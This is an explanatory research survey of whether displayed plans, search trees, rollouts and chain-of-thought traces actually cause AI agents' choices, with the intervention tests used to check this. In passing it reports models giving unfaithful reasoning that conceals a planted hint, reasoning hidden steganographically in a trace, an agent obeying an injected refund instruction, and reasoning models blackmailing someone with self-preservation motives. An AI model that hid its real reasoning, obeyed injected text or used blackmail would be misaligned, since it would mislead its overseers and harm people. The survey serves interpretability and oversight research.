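# When displayed plans, search trees and rollouts actually cause an agent's choice

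## Four kinds of displayed plan and what it means for one to cause a choice

AI agents are programs that choose actions, such as a move in a game, a motor command to a robot arm or a call to another piece of software. Many produce a record of what looks like planning before they act. A Go program builds a tree of possible continuations. A robot's software may predict the next few seconds as a sequence of images, and a language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning or a numbered list of steps. These records are displayed plans, or planning artifacts. People read them to learn why an agent acted as it did, and sometimes to catch a bad action in advance. Both uses depend on how the record is connected to the action, which differs a good deal between kinds of agent.

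*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool is a function that sets the speaker volume. The model wrote a paragraph noting that it had no way to play audio, then told the user that it could not play the song. Suppose that paragraph had been different, but the request, the tool and the network had stayed the same. If the model would still have declined, the paragraph did not cause the refusal, even though it gives a sensible reason for it.

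Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the network's internal state without changing the paragraph. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a situation into an action or into probabilities over actions. A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from those activations; here the probe put the chance of a tool call at 0.16. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. The researchers took the average activation, just before any reasoning, on requests where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the corresponding average on requests where it did not. They then added a multiple α of this difference *v* to the activations *h*, so that the network continued from *h* + α*v*.

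With α at 12, the model again wrote that the function only adjusts volume, but this time it added that the user might want the function anyway and set the volume to 100.

Both paragraphs read like deliberation that ends in a decision. But the steering changed both the text and the action, and it stayed on while the model wrote, so two explanations are possible. The altered state may have produced a different paragraph, which then led to the tool call, or it may have produced the paragraph and the call separately.

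### What produces each artifact and how it reaches the action

A search algorithm builds a **search tree** by trying out possible actions in a model of the game or environment and recording what follows. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works in MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and video games. A network first gives each action a probability (the policy prior), the search uses these probabilities to decide which branches to explore, and the program then picks an action according to how often the search visited each one. Programmers wrote that last step as a fixed rule, so the action changes if the visit counts change enough, and the network has no other way to affect it. The search may still make no difference on a given move, because it may confirm the action that the prior already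 favoured.

A **rollout** is a sequence of future states, or of states and actions, imagined using a world model, which is a learned or given model that predicts what follows from an action. Rollouts can affect an agent's choice in several ways, or not at all. A planner can generate many rollouts, score them and carry out the start of the best one. A designer can also feed a rollout to the policy network as an extra input, and training then determines how much it affects the action. Some agents use rollouts only to learn. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) compares two agents, PlaNet and Dreamer, that learn the same world model. PlaNet plans with the model before each action, while Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then acts from the policy alone. An observer shown a rollout from each agent could not tell from the images which agent had used its rollout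 to choose an action.

A **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer or action. Robots now produce reasoning traces too. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that thinks before it acts and "shows its process". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token is computed from everything already in its input. The trace therefore becomes an input to the network that picks the action. But the original request is also an input, and nothing in the architecture makes the network use the trace rather than the request.

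A **declared plan** is a list of steps that an agent states before starting on them. How the plan affects the agent's actions depends on the software around the model. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built in two ways. In one version, the plan goes as text to a general-purpose loop in which the model picks one action after each new observation and may drift from the plan. In the other, the model declares a type of plan, and ordinary code sends the task to a program whose order of operations matches that type.

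The same artifact can affect a choice very differently depending on whether a fixed rule is applied to it or a network takes it as input. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models fill in checklists and similar structures before giving a verdict, then edited the structures so that they implied a different verdict. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the edit only about 49% of the time. Most of the shortfall disappeared when an external tool worked out the verdict from the checklist. The paper calls the structures "influential context rather than stable causal mediators", which is a fair description of most text that a model writes for itself.

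### Upstream, post hoc and by-product

A situation can influence an agent's action by shaping a plan that then shapes the action, or it can influence the action directly, without any displayed plan playing a part.

A plan is *upstream* of an action when it lies on the causal path to it, so that changing the plan can change the action. It is a *by-product* when it shares causes with the action but does not influence it. It is *post hoc* when the agent produced it to fit a choice it had already made. A by-product and a post hoc plan can look alike, but only the post hoc plan was shaped by the choice.

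Research on language models uses the same diagram, with the instruction, the reasoning text and the answer as its parts. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao et al., 2024) sets out four possible structures, and *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao et al., 2025) tests models for them. In a causal chain, the text determines the answer. In a common cause, the instruction determines both the text and the answer, and the text has no effect on the answer. In a full connection, the Instruction and the text both affect the answer. In the fourth structure, isolation, neither does. To find out which structure a model followed, Fu and colleagues replaced the text with randomised reasoning and, separately, planted a wrong opinion in the instruction.

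GPT-4's written steps caused its answers in multiplication but not in addition. On addition, randomising the reasoning barely changed accuracy, from 0.998 to 0.994, while the planted opinion cut it to 0.826. On multiplication, randomising the reasoning cut accuracy from 0.816 to 0.040, and the planted opinion did no harm. On grade-school word problems, neither change had a significant effect. Fu and colleagues count this as isolation, but the instruction test measures only whether the model gives way to a stated opinion, so a model that solves the problem straight from the question would give the same result. Under both isolation and common cause, the written steps do not cause the answer.

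The dependence on difficulty also holds beyond GPT-4. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a correct trace, removed the later steps and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the two sets, which makes that comparison less reliable, but the gap was, if anything, wider when they used numerical errors on both grade-school maths and harder arithmetic.

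Being upstream also means only that changing the plan *can* change the choice. The agent may not need the plan to make that choice. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed no more than a fifth of the answers in any model, so the models mostly did not need the text. But replacing it with reasoning that pointed the wrong way changed more than half of the answers in every model.

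*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) gives this literature's standard definition of post hoc reasoning, which is reasoning that a model produces after a certain conclusion is already guaranteed. Cox and colleagues call that conclusion the pre-committed answer, and they found signs of it by steering a model's activations. In one of their examples, a model correctly judges a sentence about a sport to be implausible. When they push its activations towards "yes", it writes that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and judges the sentence plausible. The false premise fits the imposed answer too well to be an accident. It may also have helped to produce that answer, because the premise was in the model's input when it wrote the last line.

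Mixed cases like this are probably common. The opening sentences of a long trace may determine the choice, and the rest may justify it. When an agent starts with a strong leaning, the trace may still strengthen or reverse it. Such traces are often most exactly described as "partly upstream" of the choice.

### Acting now, shaping the agent, and explaining the action

People often confuse three questions about a displayed plan: whether it affected this action, whether plans of its kind shaped the agent during training, and whether its content accurately describes why the agent acted.

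An artifact's *decision-time role* is what it contributes to the action now being chosen, and its *training-time role* is what producing or predicting such artifacts contributed to the network's weights. The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward and researchers contrast decision-time planning with background planning. Hamrick and colleagues measured the two roles separately in MuZero. Agents that used search throughout training but acted without it afterwards kept a median of 90.3% of the full agent's performance, on a scale where an untrained policy scores zero, so most of what they gained from search was already in their weights. Exceptions included Go and a balancing task called Acrobot, where search at the moment of action was crucial.

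The answers differ more sharply for Dreamer. *DiffDreamer* (2026) describes DreamerV3, a later version, as training its policy "entirely on abstract trajectories imagined by the learned world model". Suppose an operator's screen shows one of these rollouts, decoded into video of a robot walking forward, while the trained robot walks forward. Deleting the video would not change the robot's next step, so it has no decision-time role. Rollouts are essential at training time, because without them there would be no policy. Even if the video forecasts the walk correctly, it does not explain what in the robot's input made it step.

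In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must be causally relevant, so that, for example, replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes, and it must be sound by the normal standards of good reasoning. The soundness condition fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues themselves note that a model can reason badly, in which case an accurate record would show bad reasoning, but they still list all four conditions as jointly necessary.

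Whether a faithful trace must be complete is contested. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that any description of a network's computation in ordinary sentences must leave things out, and that researchers often mistake these omissions for unfaithfulness. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and fail any trace that does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava found that many of the failed traces were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Barez and colleagues also allow for omissions, so the disagreement is mostly about which causes count as critical.

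Text can affect an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues recount a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had started from the hinted 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would lead there. The written 0.8 may well have contributed to the final line, but the derivation is a false account of where the 4 came from.

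### Why a causal chain is not yet an explanation

Much of the research on reasoning traces nevertheless defines faithfulness by the causal route alone. In *CASE* (2026), a decision process is faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the generated text, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the same path, question → text → answer. In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist had already made the standard objection, that this path is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer.

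A text can accurately describe a model's reasoning without causing its answer, because the text and the answer may share a cause. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer internally before it writes anything, then write out that reasoning and the answer. The text is then accurate, but it is a by-product in this report's terms because the answer does not depend on it.

The chain is not sufficient either, because the answer may depend on the text in a way a reader cannot see. In nostalgebraist's example of steganography, or hidden writing, the text appears to give B as the reason for answer A, but its exact wording also encodes a different argument for A, and the model acts on that hidden argument.

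nostalgebraist also doubted that the chain is desirable, and made the point with a thought experiment about the kind of test Lanham and colleagues ran. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back in time for the last word. If you say "French", the experimenter records you as unfaithful, since your answer did not follow from "your" reasoning. A model that ignores a corrupted trace may be in the same position. On easy questions, then, such a result shows that the model did not need the text, and says little about whether its own uncorrupted text was accurate.

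The essay misdescribed an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who slipped biasing cues into prompts. nostalgebraist had written as though the reasoning text stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, but a commenter, Reed, pointed out that the text changes too. A model told that "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is not a sensible sentence invents a reason to agree and never mentions having been told. nostalgebraist accepted this and distinguished two meanings of "text". It can mean the literal string of words, in which case the question is whether anything else in the input affects the answer. It can also mean the considerations those words express, and then the question is whether they settled the answer.

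The correction strengthens the case against sufficiency without assuming a hidden code. The cue could change the text, and the text could fully determine the answer, so the literal chain would be intact even if the stated reason was invented. The chain also fails to distinguish a model that truthfully explains an answer it had before writing the text from one that takes its answer from a planted hint and doesn't mention it, because both break the chain.

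## How to test whether a displayed plan caused an action

To find out whether a displayed plan caused an action, an experimenter changes the plan, leaves the rest of the case alone and looks at what the agent does. Write *x* for the situation (a request, a board position, a camera image), *c* for the plan the agent displayed, and P(A | *x*, *c*) for the probability that it then takes action A. The effect of putting some other text *c′* in place of the plan is

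P(A | *x*, *c′*) − P(A | *x*, *c*).

The formula does not specify *c′*. It could be an empty string, a row of dots, the same plan with one false step, or a plan from another case, and the effect can range from tiny to huge depending on the choice.

Other experiments change the situation and measure how much of that change reaches the action through the plan. Zaman and Srivastava did this with hints, such as a line telling the model that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, *c*ₕ the trace that the model writes when it sees the hint, and *p*ₕ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

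- total effect = *p*ₕ(*x*ₕ, *c*ₕ) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*)
- direct effect = *p*ₕ(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace produced without it. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the question without the hint and paste in the trace that the hint produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three smaller models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

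### The first tests on language models

In the hint test, the experimenter changes only the prompt and the model writes its own text. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who used worked examples biased towards one answer, and Anthropic later applied it to reasoning models. It detects when the text fails to mention a hint that influenced the answer, but this omission doesn't show that the text had no effect on the answer.

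Lanham and colleagues (2023) collected 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered the traces in four ways. They cut traces off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant continue from there. They replaced the whole trace with dots. They also had a model that could not see the question reword the trace.

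How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Putting dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that a trace helps only by giving the network more time to compute. Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, so its benefit probably did not come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

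A model can rely on its reasoning text without benefiting much from it. On a set of logic questions, the traces raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that task ranked second for reliance on them. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model needed the reasoning less often.

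Researchers still use all four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to compare languages with more and less training text.

### What each test changes

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | If the action changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the plan | The agent acts with no plan in front of it | Situation, network | The agent needed the plan, or its absence disrupted the agent | The agent can reach this action without the plan |
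| Truncate it | The later part disappears | Situation, opening of the plan | The missing part mattered | The situation and the opening were enough |
| Replace it with filler | Dots stand where the words were | Situation, approximate length | The content mattered | The agent did not need the content |
| Corrupt a step | One step becomes false | Situation, earlier steps | The agent used the step | The agent ignored the error or repaired it |
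| Transplant a plan | A plan from another case replaces the agent's own | Situation, network | Text can override the situation | The situation outweighs the text |
| Resample a step | The agent draws that step again | Situation, earlier steps | The outcome hung on this step or on a later one | Other draws lead to the same place, or there are no other draws |
| Reverse the order | The agent acts first and writes afterwards | Situation | Writing first made a difference | The agent did not need to write first |
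| Retrain without plans | The network's weights | Architecture, tasks | Plans shaped the agent in training | Training gained little from them |
| Edit activations | The internal state at a chosen place | Situation, and the text up to that point | That state influences the action | Other routes carry the decision, or the edit missed |

The same operations apply to non-text artifacts. An experimenter can remove a search tree by having the agent choose moves directly from the policy prior, and can transplant a rollout by giving the policy a future generated for a different scene.

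If an agent explains its action only after acting, the explanation can't have caused the action. Comparing this agent with one that writes its explanation first is harder to interpret, because the two usually come from different training runs. Retraining an agent without plans creates a similar problem, since all its weights differ from the original's. For search, Hamrick and colleagues dealt with this by separately varying its use during training and its use when the agent chooses an action.

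A narrower way to change the weights is to make the network unlearn one reasoning step and then have it answer without a trace. This tests whether the answer depends on information about the step stored in the weights, not whether it depends on the written words. Zaman and Srivastava ran this test and the filler test on traces that did not mention a hint. Llama-3.2-3B did well on the unlearning test, with at least half of the eligible traces containing a step that affected the answer. Gemma-3-4B did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test. A ranking of models by "faithfulness" would therefore depend on the test used.

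Combining tests can answer questions that a single test leaves open. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' speaker-volume example, pasting the paragraph from the steered run into an unsteered run would show how much the paragraph could influence the action by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a given situation an agent picks action A 90% of the time with its own trace in place, 85% of the time with no trace, and 30% of the time with a trace transplanted from a case that ended in action B.

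Removing the trace has an effect of 85 − 90 = −5 points, and transplanting a trace has an effect of 30 − 90 = −60 points. The experimenter who uses removal therefore reports that the trace hardly matters, while the one who uses transplanting reports that it matters a great deal.

Both are right, because the two tests measure different things. Removing the trace tests whether the agent needs that text to choose A. It doesn't, since the situation already favours A strongly and the agent's own trace, written in response to that situation, mostly supports the same choice. Transplanting a trace tests how far a different kind of text could move the agent. The transplanted trace supports a different choice, and the agent gives it enough weight to choose against A most of the time. Cox and colleagues' results with dots and with misleading reasoning show the same pattern in real models.

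Neither number measures how often the text makes a difference in ordinary use, which also depends on what the agent writes without intervention. Suppose that in this situation one trace in twenty argues for B and has the same effect as the transplanted one. The other nineteen must then lead to A about 93% of the time to give the 90% average. The traces arguing for B therefore lower the overall rate of A by only about three points, but they determine the action in most of the runs where they occur. You could discover this by drawing fresh traces from the agent, but not by removing or transplanting traces.

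The transplant also confounds the effects of the situation and the trace less than it seems to. Suppose the agent picks A 90% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second, which ended in B, when each case has its own trace. With the first case's trace, it picks A 60% of the time in the second case. Changing both the situation and the trace therefore lowers the chance of A by 85 points. Changing only the situation lowers it by 30, and changing only the trace lowers it by 60. These sum to 90 rather than 85 because changing the trace lowers the chance by only 55 points in the second situation. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total only when neither depends on the other, so a claim like "60% of the decision went through the plan" needs care.

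*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) transplanted reasoning traces in stages. It used 40 exam questions on which a hint pulled DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B towards a wrong answer, each with a trace that never mentioned the hint. The researchers pasted the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer gradually became more common, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to double-check, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

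### The effect of one step in a long run

An agent that calls tools may take dozens of steps, and an investigator often wants to know which one was responsible for the outcome. The simplest way to estimate a step's effect is to delete it and rerun what follows. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes this estimate as U(τ) − U(τ with step *i* deleted), where τ is the run and U is a score of how well it went.

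Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers to rerun the agent from the step in question. In one example, a customer message contains a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the harm, but it carries out a decision made in the previous step. Shah's software restores the exact state before a chosen step, has the same model choose again, lets the run continue and repeats this many times. It can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model.

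Redrawing one step also redraws every later one. An early step that has nothing to do with the refund will therefore seem to matter, because replaying from there makes the agent decide on the refund again. To avoid this, Shah blames the *latest* step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. When a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, Shah splits the blame between them using each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all combinations of steps held fixed or redrawn.

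Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adopts Shah's operations and rejects deletion, on the ground that an agent with a step missing is in a condition it never normally meets. A redrawn step is at least something the agent could have done. Mahale then separates three effects of redrawing step *k*, where *Y* is the new outcome and *y* the original one:

- total effect, fresh randomness = E[*Y* | redraw *k*; later steps decide again with new random draws] − *y*
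- total effect, same randomness = E[*Y* | redraw *k*; later steps decide again with the original random draws] − *y*
- direct effect = E[*Y* | redraw *k*; later steps repeat their original actions] − *y*

Mahale compares them on a constructed chain of four steps. A retrieval returns 1 or 0 with equal chance. A tool call copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's result. An irrelevant coin flip comes before the retrieval and another comes after it. In the run Mahale examines, the retrieval and the tool call both return 1, so the outcome is 1.

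| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, same randomness | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip before retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Coin flip after retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that, with fresh randomness, the first coin flip gets exactly the same score as the retrieval on every run of the chain. Reusing the original random draws removes this false effect.

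Half of the retrieval's effect passes through the tool call. If the outcome depended on the tool call alone, the retrieval would have a direct effect of zero and a total effect of −0.50. Declared plans often work this way, because a list of steps can't itself send an email or move money. It can affect the outcome only by changing later actions, so a test that holds those actions fixed will find no effect.

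A score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence either. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. Redrawing the retrieval on such a run, with the same randomness, makes the two halves of the outcome cancel, so the total effect is exactly zero even though the direct effect is 0.25 in size. Redrawing also gives zero whenever the agent is certain to make the same choice again, however important that choice was. Mahale describes this second kind of zero as "the absence of a measurement".

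Shah's rule and the same-randomness total effect often identify different steps as the cause. On 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the retrieval had the largest same-randomness effect on 52. Mahale doesn't treat this as an error in Shah's rule, since the rule locates the point where the outcome became inevitable, while the total effect locates the step whose own choice made the difference. Both methods have so far been tested on constructed chains. Mahale published a design for an experiment on a live system but did not run it.

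### Project Ariadne

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applies the corruption test to an agent's written reasoning. It replaces step *k* with one that contradicts what the agent wrote, do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), and lets the agent continue from there. A second model rates the similarity *S* of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the sensitivity score is φ = 1 − *S*. A case counts as a violation if the contradiction was strong enough but the similarity of the answers still exceeded a set threshold. The violation density ρ is the share of cases that are violations.

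Khanzadeh inverted the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and counted a violation when the agent still reached almost the same answer. The violation rate was 92% on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. In one violation, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause global warming, yet its answer barely changed. These percentages are rough because, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions, the overall rate of 76.7% comes from an audit of 30 traces.

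The paper concludes that such traces are "Reasoning Theater" and that the intermediate reasoning is non-essential on factual questions. Calling the reasoning non-essential is fair if it means that the agent could do without the forced step, but "Reasoning Theater" goes further than the test supports. The agent rewrites every step after the forced one, so φ measures a total effect, and Khanzadeh reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction in later steps and went back to its usual answer. An agent that writes out a correction and then acts on it is using its trace, yet it gets the same φ score as an agent that ignores the trace altogether. Changing the first step also gives the agent the most later steps in which to make such a correction.

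### How the tests mislead

An edit to an agent's reasoning can fail to change its action because the agent would never have written the edited text. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which reasoning models can blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the models' reasoning to discourage it, such as ones that expressed doubt or pointed out consequences. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects close to zero. When they sampled continuations from the model at the insertion point and picked one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail disappeared. Someone who tested only the handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

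Unfamiliar text can also lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine models on problems that all of them could solve. Paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy, apparently because the paraphrase had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which help a model catch its mistakes. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrasing harmless, but their traces averaged four sentences and came from a model that did not check its work this way.

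An experimenter who corrupts part of a reasoning trace can mistake an effect of its format for an effect of its content. Many maths traces end with a line stating the answer, so corrupting the last third also corrupts that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed and all the reasoning kept, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original drop came from the model copying the stated answer. Models of about 7 billion parameters usually followed a wrong final line even after correct reasoning, while a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did. Garcia recommends first measuring how well the model does from the question alone, then checking where the format states the answer, and then corrupting every position in turn.

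Somov and colleagues found that models changed their verdict more reliably when an edit broke a correct checklist than when it repaired a wrong one. Tests that corrupt a correct plan may therefore overstate how well a human could correct an agent's behavior by fixing its plan.

A model may also *re-derive* what the experimenter took out. Delete a sentence about leverage over the victim, and the model may write another a few lines later. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling again each time the content returns, and they count the attempts needed to get rid of it. They then compare the actions on runs where the content never came back with the actions on runs that contained it:

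importance = D_KL[ P(action | content absent throughout) ‖ P(action | content present) ],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Sentences about self-preservation went away after one to four attempts and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out the blackmail plan mattered more. With ordinary resampling, which lets the content return, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important. In this scenario the stated motive seems to have done little, although it is the sentence a reader would probably notice first.

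Later steps can correct for a change without restoring the original content. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested mostly recovered from edits containing false steps, random characters or passages of Wikipedia, but did worse when the edit came early. Recovery could more than triple the length of the trace, so reaching the same answer sometimes took much more work. Later steps can also counteract a change or amplify it, as when one wrong retrieval leads an agent to take a different branch. In Mahale's example of counteraction, a document supports approving a loan but also makes a later checking step raise a flag. The direct and indirect effects then have opposite signs, and the "share" of the effect that passes through later steps can exceed 100%.

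The last of these errors concerns probes, which can find information in a network's activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network's state that correspond to the objects, yet overwriting those parts with values from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting them did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models, where the internal features that line up best with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

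If a probe decodes "B" from the activations halfway through a reasoning trace, the model may have settled on B, or it may just be about to write the letter. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the final answer and the candidate about to be named, using puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, the probe for the upcoming candidate identified it 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to decode. Han and colleagues also tried steering the activations, but the steering failed their validity check, so they leave open whether either signal causes anything.

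### When the test changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) found that the measured dependence of an answer on its trace can vary severalfold with the method of intervention. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed written format. They changed one digit in an intermediate sum and checked whether the next number followed from the changed digit or the original. On average, it followed from the changed digit 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy a finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the correct one.

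Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the edit and working around it, rather than writing the steps partly for show. To test this, they recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next, from unedited runs and forced the network to use them on edited runs. For one addition step, the share of outputs that followed the changed digit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. Forcing patterns from other *edited* runs gave 14.7%, so freezing attention does not by itself explain the rise.

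The result also depended on which layers were edited. Swapping in the altered digit's activations in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, mostly produced the altered sum, while swapping them in earlier or later layers mostly produced the original one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for problems, and that this check does not catch edits made after it.

On this account, editing the text understates how much the model relies on it in ordinary runs. But 73.3% may not be the true figure either, because forced attention is also an unnatural condition and may stop the network from doing a calculation it normally does in parallel with reading the text. Kang and colleagues note that interventions can err in both directions, because other parts of a network may compensate for the damage, or an edit may activate a normally dormant pathway.

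They also let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of these (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it stated the correct sum as though the faulty steps had led to it. In the remaining 10%, it invented a step that made the error harmless, for example turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. Inventing such a step looks like reasoning towards a known answer, but the edit prompted it, so it is weak evidence that the model does the same when its text is unedited.

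*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly can't tell when their reasoning has been edited. Four large open models, including a bigger version of the one that Kang and colleagues used, did only modestly better than chance at telling whether someone had altered a trace, even when warned that this might have happened. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the trace was missing. This is compatible with the finding that models work around edits, because a wrong digit in a simple sum is much easier to detect than a missing passage, and a network can compensate for an error without being able to report it. An experimenter therefore can't rule out compensation by asking the model whether it noticed anything.

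## When a search tree changes the move

Taking away a search tree disturbs an agent much less than editing its reasoning text. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and in programs built like it, the network receives a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the likely result. The network never receives the tree as input, so it can't compensate when the tree is missing. An experimenter can compare the move the network rates highest with the move the search picked in the same position.

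### How the search picks a move

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts from the current position, called the root, and adds positions to the tree over a fixed number of simulations. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, set out AlphaZero's version. For each action *a* in a position *s*, the program stores the number of visits so far, *N*(*s*, *a*), the average value those visits returned, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and the network's prior, *P*(*s*, *a*). One simulation has four steps:

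1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it reaches the end of the game or a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree and gets the network's priors for the actions there.
3. Evaluation: it takes the network's estimate of the new position as the result of the simulation, or the actual result if the game is over.
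4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adds one to each visit count and updates each average value, reversing the sign wherever the opponent was to move.

The score in the selection step comes from a formula known as PUCT:

score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The first term favours actions that have turned out well. The second favours actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the program tries the action. The exploration constant *c* balances the two. In the MuZero agents that Hamrick and colleagues studied, *c* starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. MuZero runs the same search over internal states produced by a learned model instead of real board positions.

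Outside training, after the last simulation, the program plays the root action with the most visits, the rule given in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026). During training, the network also learns to predict the visit counts, so past searches shape the priors that guide later ones.

A small one-player game from Frankston and Howard shows how searching deeper in a tree can change the move. Going left at the root ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between a score of −3 and a score of 2. If the agent made the second choice at random, going right would be worth −0.5 on average, and going left would look better. If the search also improves the second choice, the estimated value of going right rises to nearly 2. Starting from a network that gives each move equal probability, Frankston and Howard's variant of MCTS puts 98.4% of the probability on going right after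 about 1,000 simulations.

The values in the tree affect the move only through the visit counts. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) points out that when a simulation reaches a very good position late in the search, many more simulations may be needed before the visit counts reflect it. A finished tree can therefore show a higher average value for one move while the program plays another. In that case, someone who looks for the line with the highest value would predict the wrong move.

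### A worked example

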